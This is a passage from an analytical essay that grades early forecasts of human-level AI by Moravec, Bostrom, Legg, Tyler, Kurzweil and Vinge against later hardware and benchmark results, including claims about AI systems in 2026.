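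To check it, take the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that Nvidia began selling in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or very roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. Nvidia rates it at about 105 trillion 32-bit operations a second:

- Moravec's brain: 100 million MIPS = 10^8 × 10^6 = 10^14 instructions a second
- The card: 105 teraflops = 1.05 × 10^14 operations a second

The match is almost exact, but it depends on several assumptions. The conversion treats one floating-point operation as one instruction. Nvidia counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, so counting it as one instruction would halve the card's score. The calculation also uses the card's theoretical peak, whereas Moravec took his MIPS ratings from benchmark programs that tested memory as well as arithmetic. The price covers only the card, not the rest of the computer.

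The largest assumption is that a graphics chip counts toward Moravec's figure. He defined that figure in terms of a universal computer, one that can run any program well. By that standard he gave Deep Blue only about 1,000 MIPS. He had also spent a sabbatical trying to fit a robot program onto a machine with 4,096 small processors, which communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it. An ordinary desktop processor with sixteen cores, running at 5 billion cycles a second and completing four instructions per cycle, reaches about 320,000 MIPS, roughly 1/300 of Moravec's figure.

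The graphics chip still seems the fairer test, because it suits neural networks and nearly all current AI runs on similar hardware. Another commentator, Dan Clemmensen, questioned in 1998 whether the cheap machine needed to be general-purpose. Moravec agreed that specialised hardware sometimes helps but suspected that its advantage "may be fleeting". Clemmensen has turned out to be right on this point. By 2009 Legg was reporting that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10^13 operations a second, and that such cards sped up the training of some neural networks about a hundredfold.

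Moravec also estimated that a brain needs 100 million megabytes of memory, or 100 terabytes, at one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. People rarely check this part of his forecast. He expected memory to keep up with speed because computers had always had about one megabyte per MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of what he estimated. On anything like current trends, cheap machines won't gain that much working memory in the three years left before 2030. Moravec was far too optimistic about memory, though he was right about speed if the chip is chosen favorably.

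### Bostrom's dates for human-equivalent hardware

Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as his lower estimate for a brain. For the upper one he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron separately:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom rounded his upper estimate to 10^17 operations a second, though his dates fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17 better. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, so reaching the unrounded figure would take a little over seventeen doublings. Bostrom considered doubling times of twelve and eighteen months, which gave 2015 or 2024 for the upper estimate and between 2004 and 2008 for the lower one. These dates were already in the 10 December 1997 version of the paper (Bostrom 1997), so he did not adjust them later as new machines appeared.

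Both estimates came true on time. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 on LINPACK in 2018, and Fugaku passed the unrounded figure in 2020. From 1997 to 2020, the record doubled about every fifteen months, halfway between Bostrom's two assumptions. He had trusted the trend too little, since he thought that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, had little predictive value beyond about 2012.

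Bostrom's forecasts were less accurate when he relied on a manufacturer's plans. In 2000 he wrote that IBM's Blue Gene would exceed 10^15 operations a second and be ready in about 2005, but IBM's machine at that time was about a quarter as fast. Legg's forecast of an exaflop machine in 2019 was also based on an IBM plan. In both cases, extrapolating the long-term trend would have been more accurate than relying on IBM's announcement.

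Bostrom allowed leading AI laboratories ten extra years, so they should reach the upper estimate by some time between 2025 and 2034. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system that uses H100 chips, scored 561 petaflops on the June 2026 list. That is more than twice what the upper estimate requires, so this forecast is correct too.

Bostrom correctly forecast when computers would reach certain speeds, but he was guessing that those speeds would match a human brain, so reaching them doesn't show that human-equivalent hardware exists. His 2005 postscript mentions the Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate neurons in much finer detail. Simulating a whole brain that way in real time would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, about nine times what LineShine reaches on LINPACK. Bostrom treated this as a possible upper bound and thought that much simpler simulated neurons would probably be enough.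 If he was wrong, the human-equivalent hardware he dated to "as early as 2004" still does not exist.

### Legg's proto-AGI

On 31 December 2011, Legg left his distribution for human-level AI unchanged and added a nearer-term prediction. He expected to see an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. This would be a single system with several basic abilities, essentially all learned rather than programmed in, and it would also solve a range of simple problems, including unfamiliar ones.

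By then researchers had built learned versions of nearly every component, but in separate systems. Gato, which DeepMind announced in May 2022, combined most of them in one neural network:

| Component | Separate systems by the end of 2019 | Gato (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic vision | Yes: networks had been classifying photographs well since 2012 | Yes |
| Basic sound processing | Yes: learned speech recognition was in everyday use | No |
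| Basic movement control | Yes: OpenAI's robot hand could turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube | Yes: it stacked blocks with a real robot arm |
| Basic language | Yes: OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs | Yes, but poorly: it captioned images and held simple conversations |
| Simple problems, including new ones | In part, within narrow fields such as board games | In part: it usually needed further training on a new task |

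Even these separate systems were not always learned end to end. For example, a conventional program worked out the moves for the Rubik's Cube, and the hand was trained only to carry them out.

Gato had about 1.2 billion weights, and DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, including Atari games, conversation and robot control. On more than 450 of them, it scored at least half as well as the expert it had learned from. It was general in that it used the same weights for every task, although it was mediocre at many of them.

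If Gato counts as the kind of system Legg forecast, it arrived about two and a half years later than he expected. His forecast was arguably closer than that, because a determined team could probably have built something similar in 2019, and nobody was trying very hard. But Legg had said that he expected to *see* such a system, so the fact that one was possible doesn't make his forecast correct.

The objections to counting Gato are that it could not hear and that it learned almost entirely by imitating recordings of other programs and people. Whether it was "impressive" is also subjective. A strict grader would wait for a later system that added sound, which would mean Legg's forecast missed by even more. Either way, the forecast missed its deadline but correctly described what AI researchers would build next, which most of the expired forecasts did not. Legg had some influence over the result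 as a co-founder of DeepMind, yet the forecast was still too early.

In 1998, Moravec predicted that robots would move and perceive about as well as a lizard by 2010. He named no test for this, so the prediction can't be graded in the same way.

### Generative models and games

In 2009 Legg also thought that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most high-level processing, would be "the really tough nut to crack", and that neuroscientists would not be much help with it for at least five years. Instead he expected machine learning to produce generative models within ten years that could "essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI". A generative model learns the patterns in its data well enough to produce new examples, as GPT-2 does with text.

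Legg was right about the general direction. By the end of 2019, generative models were producing convincing text and photographs of faces, and researchers had built them without first understanding the cortex. Most of the specific techniques he listed, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis, had faded by then. GPT-2 used the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. No one could test in 2019 whether such models could fill the role of cortex within an AGI, because no AGI existed. Legg therefore deserves partial credit for the kind of model he predicted, but his claim as worded can't be clearly graded.

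In 2011, an interviewer asked Legg what milestone would make him expect human-level AI within five years. He called the question difficult, then suggested a machine that learns "a really wide range of games" from what it perceives and transfers its understanding from one game to another. At that point, he said, "I think we'll be getting close."

DeepMind met the first half of this fairly soon. By 2015 it had a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image, but the program started from nothing with each game. Gato played many games with one set of weights, though it copied expert players. SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is a better match for the second half. According to DeepMind, this research system plays a variety of three-dimensional games from the screen and can apply what it learned about mining in one game to harvesting in another. People can reasonably disagree about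 how wide a range is "really wide". If SIMA 2 counts, the interviewer's five years would run to late 2030. Legg said only that the field would be getting close, so a later arrival would not clearly prove him wrong.

### From hardware to arrival dates

A forecaster in 1997 who knew the exact speed of every future supercomputer would still have been unsure whether machines would match a brain's computing power in 2005 or some time after 2026. The brain estimates in Bostrom's paper and its postscripts range from 10^14 to 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a factor of 200,000. Even at the rapid pace of 1997 to 2020, computers need about twenty-two years to speed up by that much.

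The right figure for the brain would not have been enough either, because it covers only the power needed to *run* a finished program, and training one can take far more. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which would have taken a computer with Moravec's 10^14 operations a second about a century. Moravec did foresee that factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers, but he did not account for this in his date. He also assumed that AI would have to wait for cheap machines, whereas AI companies now spend billions of dollars on computers for training.

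Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that Moravec took his examples from fields such as chess and vision, where everyone agreed that speed was the bottleneck. Many AI researchers, he said, had chosen other problems because they thought the bottleneck there was a lack of knowledge, which faster computers might not help with. Moravec admitted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but maintained that computing power set the pace under ordinary conditions. Since then, progress in language and general knowledge has also followed large increases in computing power, which supports Moravec's view, although those systems also needed vast amounts of text.

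In his paper, Bostrom was right about hardware but wrong about software. He thought that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, "doesn't scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons, and he looked to neuroscience for a replacement by about 2012. None came, and developers now use backpropagation to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. He was also unsure where the detailed feedback that the method requires could come from. Language models get it by predicting the next word of existing text.

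Legg rightly separated computing power from algorithms in 2009. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any longer and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. More computing power would help them search and let them use less efficient methods. He therefore could not predict from his hardware graph when human-level AI would arrive, and his date of 2025 depended on a separate judgement about how fast the algorithms would improve.

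By the estimate that Moravec and Bostrom both used, computing power equal to a human brain's existed in 2005, as forecast. Slow hardware therefore does not explain why people were wrong to expect human-level AI within a few years of that point.

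## Forecasts given as distributions or long intervals

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, posted on 7 December 2009, Legg turned his ten-year-old forecast of 2025 into a distribution with a mode of 2025, a mean of 2028 and a 90% region from 2018 to 2036. On 31 December 2011 he repeated the forecast unchanged, specifying that the distribution was log-normal and adding the condition that nothing like a nuclear war intervened.

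A log-normal distribution is a lopsided bell curve. It starts from a fixed date, rises fairly steeply and falls slowly, so it suits an event that has not happened yet and might take much longer than expected. Given the starting date, two numbers determine the curve. Legg gave the mode and the mean, so readers can calculate the median, which his post left out.

### Working out the median

Take January 2010 as the start, just after Legg's post. The mode is then 15 years away and the mean 18. If *m* is the median wait and σ measures how widely the curve spreads, every log-normal distribution obeys two rules:

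- mode = m × e^(−σ²)
- mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

Dividing the mean by the mode removes *m* and gives the spread:

- mean / mode = e^(3σ²/2)
- σ² = (2/3) × ln(18/15) = 0.12, so σ is about 0.35

Multiplying the mode by the square of the mean removes σ and gives the median:

- mode × mean² = m³
- m = (15 × 18²)^(1/3) = 16.9 years

Legg's even-odds date was therefore about the end of 2026.

The choice of starting date hardly affects the median. Counted from January 2012, just after he restated the forecast, the mode is 13 years away and the mean 16. The median is then (13 × 16²)^(1/3) = 14.9 years away, still at the end of 2026 and about three days earlier than before. Taking "2025" and "2028" to mean the middle of those years rather than the start has a larger effect, moving the median to the middle of 2027.

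On the fitted curve, 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but Legg gave it only about a 7% chance. He gave about a 44% chance to arrival by the end of that year and 49% by early October 2026. If human-level AI has not arrived, his old point forecast was wrong, but this is only weak evidence against his distribution, because he thought this outcome about as likely as not.

In late 2023 Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50-50 chance by 2028. Press coverage presented this as the forecast from his blog, where 2028 had in fact been the mean. The mix-up turns out to be harmless. Seen from 2010, the fitted curve gives a 63% chance by the end of 2028. By October 2023, however, about 28% of the probability lay in years that had already gone by without the event. Removing that share and rescaling the rest gives:

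(63 − 28) / (100 − 28) = 49%

Legg was therefore making almost exactly the same forecast fourteen years later, although he now applies the 50% to what he calls "minimal AGI". If human-level AI has still not arrived as of October 2026, the same calculation gives a new even-odds date of about spring 2031.

### The upper tail

The fitted curve is close to Legg's 90% region if he gave the shortest range that contains 90% of the probability, as he probably did. On the curve, that range runs from early 2018 to the middle of 2037, with about 2% of the probability before it and 8% after it. A region with 5% on each side would not fit a log-normal curve. Its ends are 8 and 26 years from January 2010, so the median would be the square root of 8 × 26, or 14.4 years. That falls in 2024, before the mode, but the median of a log-normal curve always comes after the mode.

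Earlier in 2011, he had given rather different figures. When a LessWrong interviewer asked him by what years he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

| Chance that human-level AI has arrived | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve, from January 2010 | 2019.5 | 2020.8 | 2026.9 | 2036.5 | 2040.1 |
| Fitted curve, from January 2012 | 2020.1 | 2021.3 | 2026.9 | 2036.1 | 2039.5 |
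| Interview, 2011 | – | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | – |

The interview and the fitted curve nearly agree on the middle years but not on the late ones. In the interview, Legg left a 10% chance that human-level AI would come after 2050, while the fitted curve leaves less than 1%. A third version comes from David McFadzean's graph of the forecast, which *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* linked to. Commenters who later discussed it took Legg to be giving a 95% chance by 2045, about five years after the fitted curve reaches 95%.

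The interview answers are consistent with each other. Counted from January 2010, they are 8, 18 and 40 years away, each about 2.2 times the one before, as they would be on a log-normal curve. But that curve is much wider than the one on Legg's blog, with a σ of about 0.63, a mode of 2022 and a mean of 2032. Legg may have remembered 2018 and 2028 from his blog and reused them as percentiles, though 2018 had originally been the lower end of a range and 2028 a mean.

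How much a late arrival would count against Legg depends on which version of his forecast a grader uses. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2036, it will have missed the 90% region. The fitted curve gives that outcome a chance of about 9%, so it would be a real failure, though not an astonishing one. The wider curve gives it about 26%, and by that curve a late arrival would not count seriously against him until 2050. The 2009 region seems the right one to hold him to, because he worked it out deliberately and reaffirmed the forecast behind it after the interview.

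The condition about nuclear war has held so far. The interviewer set a looser condition, asking Legg in an explanatory note to assume no wars, no disasters and favourable politics. Read literally, that would excuse almost any wrong forecast. But the condition in the main question was only that no global catastrophe halts progress, and nothing has halted progress in AI since 2011.

### Shulman's objection

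Carl Shulman doubted that equally well-informed people would choose similar years. He objected mainly to Legg's 90% confidence in a window of less than twenty years, and put three exclamation marks after the figure. He argued that if others had reached different conclusions, Legg needed a good explanation of why before he could be so confident.

Suppose, for example, that Legg meets an equally well-informed sceptic who gives only a 10% chance to the years from 2018 to 2036, and Legg can find no reason to trust his own judgement more. He should then give both views equal weight, which would cut his 90% to 50%. He could keep 2025 as his most likely year, but his range of years would have to be much wider to contain 90% of the probability again.

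Legg explained that very few people followed current theoretical neuroscience, cared about how it might help someone design a general AI, and also thought about the growth of computing power. Another commenter had read a fair number of neuroscience papers and found little in them that seemed relevant to AI. Legg answered with the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Many people had told him it had nothing to do with general AI, but he said the brain uses a version of it, which is a good hint that it can be part of a working design. He argued that as such hints accumulate, the range of designs a researcher has to search shrinks exponentially.

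Legg was less convincing about Josh Tenenbaum, the dissenter Shulman had named, because he set aside an expert's disagreement on the basis of a few disappointing papers. "Let's hope that he's right," he replied, before saying that cognitive science was unlikely to help much with general AI. When Shulman asked how much of it he had seen, Legg admitted that he had not seen a lot, and that the example papers people had once sent him had seemed "shaky and speculative".

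His explanation has held up only in part. He was right that reinforcement learning mattered, since developers now use it to train language models. But most of the progress behind those models came from machine learning, without the detailed knowledge of the brain that was supposed to set Legg apart from those who disagreed with him. About a year after the exchange, a commenter pointed to a survey that made Legg look unusual. The 26 people surveyed had contributed to a volume on emerging technologies, backed by the US National Science Foundation, and their median date for AI functionally equivalent to a human brain was 2085.

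Shulman's objection would still hold even if human-level AI arrived within the window. That outcome would also be consistent with a 50% forecast for those years, so it couldn't show that 90% was the better number. It would show only that the sceptics had been too sceptical.

### Tyler's curve

In the comments under Legg's post, Tim Tyler wrote that his own estimate, dated October 2008, seemed to match Legg's "to the year". He had presented it as a curve at the end of a video talk, *How long before superintelligence?*, which shares its title with Bostrom's paper. The curve is roughly bell-shaped and peaks around 2025, with what he called a "fairly substantial spread".

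Legg's 2025 was for human-level AI and Tyler's was for superintelligence, so Tyler's forecast was bolder despite the shared date. The difference may have seemed small to him, because he expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI.

Unusually, he rejected most of the standard methods. He expected human-level hardware in supercomputers around 2010 and in desktop computers around 2020, but he treated those dates only as the earliest possible ones, since nobody knew how to write the software. He also rejected Kurzweil's argument that the brain's design must be manageable because it fits in the human genome. He pointed out that even a design that fits on a CD-ROM leaves far too many possibilities to search. He thought the history of evolution couldn't show how hard the problem was either, because human brains might have evolved through a run of flukes. He expected copying the brain to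 work eventually, but thought it might take until well into the second half of the century.

That left Tyler with intelligence tests. He proposed plotting machines' scores on many tasks over time to see when they reached human level, as people had done with chess ratings before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He thought the best single test was the board game Go, which the top programs then played at strong amateur level. He warned that a specialised program might master Go before machines were broadly intelligent, but he expected mastering Go to bring machines "within spitting distance" of broad intelligence.

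Go turned out to be a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016, when no machine was close to broad human ability. Anyone relying on Go alone would have expected human-level AI soon afterwards. Tyler's advice to use many tests from different fields was better than his choice of Go as his favourite.

He also reproduced a 1997 survey in which Go programmers and players estimated when a program would become world champion. Of the 28 who gave a year, four named 2010 or earlier and the other 24 named 2023 or later. The median answer was in the 2090s, more than seventy years too late. Experts can evidently be far too pessimistic about a problem they know well, the opposite of Yudkowsky and Goertzel's mistake.

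Tyler's forecast is a bell-shaped curve that peaks in 2025, but he gave no figure for its spread, so it is hard to say when the forecast would fail. Few people would claim that a superintelligence exists in October 2026, but the curve leaves about half its probability for years after 2025, so this is not yet strong evidence against it. If there is still no superintelligence by 2040, most readers would probably judge the curve too early.

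### Bostrom's first third of the century

Bostrom set out a case for superintelligence by about 2033. He did not show how he arrived at that date, but the steps in his argument roughly add up to it. In his slowest scenario, supercomputers would match a brain in 2024, and AI laboratories might wait up to ten more years for similar machines, which gives 2034. In his faster scenarios, the laboratories would have the hardware well before that. He hoped that neuroscience would have supplied the principles for the software by then, and he expected human-level AI to lead to superintelligence soon after.

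Bostrom expected that last step to be short for several reasons. Even if nobody improved the software, eighteen months of hardware progress would make a human-level AI think twice as fast. A few more doublings would produce what he called "weak superintelligence", a mind with human abilities and much greater speed. AIs could also copy skills from one another without repeating the training. Weak superintelligence might not count toward the 2033 date, however, because a fast but otherwise ordinary mind might not fit his own definition of superintelligence.

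Bostrom did not change the date in the postscripts to his paper. In August 2000 he reported that hardware was moving somewhat faster than expected and that software progress was harder to quantify. By October 2005 he had seen no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and thought much of the paper could be rewritten. In March 2008 he saw more interest in general AI but still no major breakthrough, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

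A website that helped visitors draw their own probability curves soon restated Bostrom's estimate for superintelligence as a less than 50% chance of *human-level* AI by 2033. That does not follow, because human-level AI has to arrive before superintelligence or at the same time. Bostrom could have thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2033 and still doubted that superintelligence would arrive by then.

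His other early forecast is weaker and extends further into the future. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) argued that human-level machine intelligence "might well appear" within fifty years, so by about 2050. He concluded that nobody had good grounds for dismissing the possibility. That conclusion is almost impossible to prove wrong, because it would be reasonable even if such machines never appeared. He was also more cautious about what would follow. He wrote that if computers kept doubling in speed every two years, machines could think over a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years of human-level AI, but he allowed that AI research might run into diminishing returns.

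If no superintelligence exists by the end of 2033, the case in Bostrom's 1997 abstract will have been wrong about the period, and his 2008 estimate will look sensible. If one does exist, the case will look excellent and the estimate too low. One of the two will look good either way, so he should not get full credit for it. The 2008 estimate is the better candidate for his actual forecast because it was his view after considering both sides. But "less than 50%" could mean 45% or 5%, which would be graded very differently.

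### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil's date has the clearest test because he bet on part of it. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out the rules, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the winner chooses which charity receives the proceeds.

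The forecasting-market page *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the terms of the test, which is much more demanding than a short chat with a stranger. Three judges try to identify the one computer among four candidates; the other three are people. Each judge interviews every candidate by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews.

Only a test that the Foundation arranges counts, which protects the bet from publicity stunts. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. To his credit, Kurzweil rejected the result even though it seemed to favour him. He tried the chatbot, found it lacking and posted the transcript. He expects a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passes.

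Kurzweil loses if no computer has passed the Foundation's test by the end of 2029. Forecasters have generally counted all of that year, though "by 2029" could also mean before it begins. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

Winning the bet would not prove Kurzweil right that an AI will do everything people can by 2029, because 24 hours of text messages can't test whether a machine can run a laboratory or look after a patient. A machine could also have those abilities and lose because it was bad at pretending to be human. The broader claim will have failed if, at the end of 2029, people can still name one clear example of ordinary human work that no AI can do. Kurzweil has expressed high confidence in his date but has not given a probability, so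 a miss would not show exactly how overconfident he had been.

### Vinge's two deadlines

Vinge gave two different end dates in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In the abstract, he wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". He presented the essay at a symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993, so that deadline passed at the end of March 2023. Later in the essay, he mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To avoid the same vagueness, Vinge added his range of 2005 to 2030.

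Vinge offered this as a more precise version of the thirty-year claim, but it extended his deadline by nearly eight years. In the body of the essay, he said that he expected the creation of a superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he was wrong, as nobody had created one by March 2023. The abstract mentions only the *means* to create one, and the necessary computers and methods may already have existed in 2023. As with Bukatin's forecast, that possibility is very hard to disprove.

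The longer interval has not yet ended. Vinge still found it reasonable in 2003, when he wrote the notes that accompany the essay's reprint in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). The range may have come from hardware estimates. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's interval is almost the same, even though he expected the software to arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

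He also wrote in 1993 that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. That did not happen, so the forecast passed an early test. By 2003 he thought the strongest argument against a Singularity was that programmers might never learn to organise so much computing power. He recommended watching large software projects and attempts to apply ideas from biology to massively parallel computers. Neural networks running on graphics chips fit the second description well and have been very successful.

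Vinge's forecast will be wrong if nobody has created a superhuman intelligence by the end of 2030. He said only that he would be "surprised" to be wrong, which might mean a 20% chance or a 2% chance. His forecast also covers more than AI. It would come true if a computer network were to "wake up", if people became superhumanly intelligent by working closely with computers, or if biologists improved the human brain.

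Working closely with computers is the route most likely to cause an argument. Vinge thought it would probably be easier than building an AI from nothing, and in places he set a rather low bar for it. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. By 2030 his defenders will surely be able to find people who do extraordinary things with the help of AI. But Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to bring "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and a skilled person with a very good assistant would not be enough for that.

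## Whether human-level AI has arrived by late 2026

In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said that human-level AI had arrived, referring to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Grading Legg's forecast requires deciding whether they were right, but in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he wrote only "roughly human level AGI" and didn't specify any tasks, test or judge.

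Two years later he told an interviewer that "human level" was a rather vague term, and that a machine would no doubt be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. This describes the systems of 2026 well, but it leaves open how many subhuman abilities a human-level machine can have, which is the subject of much of the present dispute.

### The competing definitions

Legg is now more precise. On a Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025, he defined "minimal AGI" as a machine that no longer fails at cognitive tasks in ways that would be surprising in a person (the date comes from Frontier Voices, a website that profiles AI researchers). According to The Decoder, he also proposed a test. The system must first pass a wide range of ordinary human cognitive tasks. Teams of people then spend months searching for weak points, with access to every detail of the system, and it passes if they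 find none.

Other definitions compare the machine with different people:

- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, helped write a definition published in October 2025. It sets the standard at a well-educated adult and gives equal weight to ten abilities, among them reasoning, vision and long-term memory. By that measure OpenAI's GPT-5 scored a little under 60%.
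- OpenAI's charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), used a machine better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Metaculus uses lists of tasks rather than comparing machines with a particular kind of person. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a text-only Turing test, work out ambiguous pronouns in trick sentences, do well on the math section of an American college-entrance exam, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. Its harder question, on "general AI", requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems, and control a robot that assembles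 a model car.

A machine that did every desk job as well as the average person who holds that job would probably count as a minimal AGI. It would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because average performance is below the 90th percentile, or OpenAI's, because it would match people without outperforming them. If it couldn't control a robot, it would also not meet the criteria of Metaculus's harder question.

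### What the best systems can do

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in 2026.

Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. When ARC Prize ran Astra at low effort, it scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter. Astra therefore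 seems to fail mostly because it loses track of what it has worked out, not because it can't work it out.

The higher score is the fairer measure of what Astra can do, because people also remember their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize reasonably replies that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The Standard harness is also the only way to compare different companies' models on equal terms.

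Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. The comparison is demanding because the median excludes everyone who failed the level. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of ordinary life.

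The best AI systems are now far better at mathematics than the ordinary person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model, and credited Claude with the crucial steps.

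Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out that Lean can't confirm that the statement proved is the famous problem. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, set out the theorems as they appear in the code and explained why they match the famous problem. He also ran four machine checks, which finished without errors on 21 November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

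People don't yet understand the argument well. Alpöge admits that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and the readable version Rubinstein is drafting still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. Still, the machine checks are strong evidence that the proof is correct. The proof is weaker evidence of human-level AI, because a specialist chose the approach and worked with the model for months.

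A system that nobody has shown to be even a minimal AGI has proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the sort of achievement Legg reserved for full AGI. In his two stages, machines master ordinary tasks before exceptional ones, but in mathematics the order seems to have been the reverse.

A claim that Astra is a human-level AI also has to rest on what Astra can do, not on the combined achievements of different systems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes this point about another mathematical result, OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for moving fluids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

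### Turing tests

For decades, many people would have accepted passing the Turing test as a sign of human-level AI. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes the set-up of a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego. Each judge talked by text with a person and a machine for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

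GPT-4.5 did this well only when the experimenters instructed it to play a particular kind of person. Without those instructions, its score fell to 36%. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that a machine would fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes, a standard GPT-4.5 beat even with the lower score.

The test in the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor is much harder to pass. *A wager on the Turing test* requires a machine to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must believe it is human, and when the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three real people. Each judge has two hours with each candidate, which is long enough to teach it something new and come back to that later, or to wait for it to contradict itself. There is no sign that any machine has passed this test, and the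 five-minute result doesn't show that one could.

The short Turing test turned out to measure less than people expected. GPT-4.5 could pass it in 2025, when few people thought the model could do most human work. An early forecaster who named a year for "passing the Turing test" may therefore deserve credit for predicting that result, but not for predicting human-level AI.

### Long tasks, research and physical work

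METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model completes about half the time. By July 2026 that figure had reached 12 to 24 hours, around the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and it had been doubling every four months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin gives several reasons for caution. The tasks are mostly well-specified software problems, which AI does best. METR also compares the models with people who are new to the code, and an experienced employee might finish some of the tasks in a tenth of the time.

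His most important point is that models are too unreliable for an employer to do without people. By METR's rule of thumb, a 50% success rate means that models always complete about a third of the tasks, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. Running a model again helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

Even a small daily failure rate can make a long project likely to fail. Suppose a system gets through a day's work correctly 95% of the time, and a mistake on any day ruins the project. Its chance of finishing twenty days of work is 0.95^20, or about 36%. This estimate is too low if the system can find and fix its own mistakes, as people do, but how often it does so is hard to measure.

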